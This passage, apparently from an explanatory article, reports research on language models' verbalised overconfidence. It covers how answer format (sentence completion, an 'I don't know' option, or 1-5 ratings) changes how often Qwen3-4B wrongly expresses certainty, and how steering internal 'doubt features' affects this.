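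Another way to apply the human research is to have a model assign a probability to every possible answer, which makes it consider the alternatives. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% also prevents the error of the six open models, which gave four options a combined probability of up to 315%. But models can still be far too confident, as they were when Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities this way on the law school puzzles. The study had no version without the alternatives for comparison, so considering them may still have reduced the overconfidence.

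### Words, refusals and numbers

Whether a model admits doubt also depends on the required form of its answer. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) tested this in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, using short stories in which logic determines whether certainty is justified. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The pencil must be in the blue box if the story rules out the other two, but it only might be there if the story rules out just the white one.

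The researchers gave 150 stories with a certain answer and 300 without one to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with extended reasoning turned off. They used three formats. The model completed a sentence about the object, answered a question with the option of saying "I don't know", or rated its confidence from 1 to 5. When the answer was certain, the model consistently expressed certainty. When it wasn't, the model wrongly expressed certainty this often:

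| Format | Wrong certainty |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence, for example with "is" or "might be" | 14% |
| Answering or saying "I don't know" | 27% |
| Rating confidence from 1 to 5 | 80% |

Only a rating of 5 counted as certain, so the last figure would have been at least as high under a looser definition. But the three prompts differed in more than format. The second included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model couldn't determine the answer, while the rating prompt did not. The rating prompt also had the model rate its confidence about the answer to a yes-or-no question without answering it first. A model could reasonably be certain that the story doesn't settle the question, and therefore rate its confidence 5.

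To find out why the formats differed, Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for features (patterns of activity inside the model) that made it express certainty or doubt. They found a small group that pushed it towards words such as "might". When they suppressed the 20 most important of these doubt features, the model stopped expressing doubt even where it had previously done so correctly. Suppressing the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect. They conclude that the model sounds certain by default and expresses doubt only when the doubt features are active enough.

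Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and changed 30 of 82 wrong answers to "I don't know", but it corrected only 1 of 241 ratings. In the rating cases, the model had given the rating "5" an average probability of 95%, which left the features little chance to change it. The features that helped the model express doubt in words therefore had almost no influence on its ratings.

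Mazzaccara and colleagues also strengthened the features on questions about probable and improbable events, which resembles the test with easy questions. On probable events, such as starting a fire with kindling, some answers became slightly less certain, but the most certain ones didn't change. On improbable events, such as chopping a carrot with a sword, doubt increased further as they strengthened the features, so the added doubt was at least partly selective.

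These results come from one small model, and larger models or models that reason at length may behave differently. They still matter for anyone testing a critical prompt, because a researcher who recorded only the ratings would miss the effect of a prompt that made a model write "might" instead of "is" but left its rating at 5.
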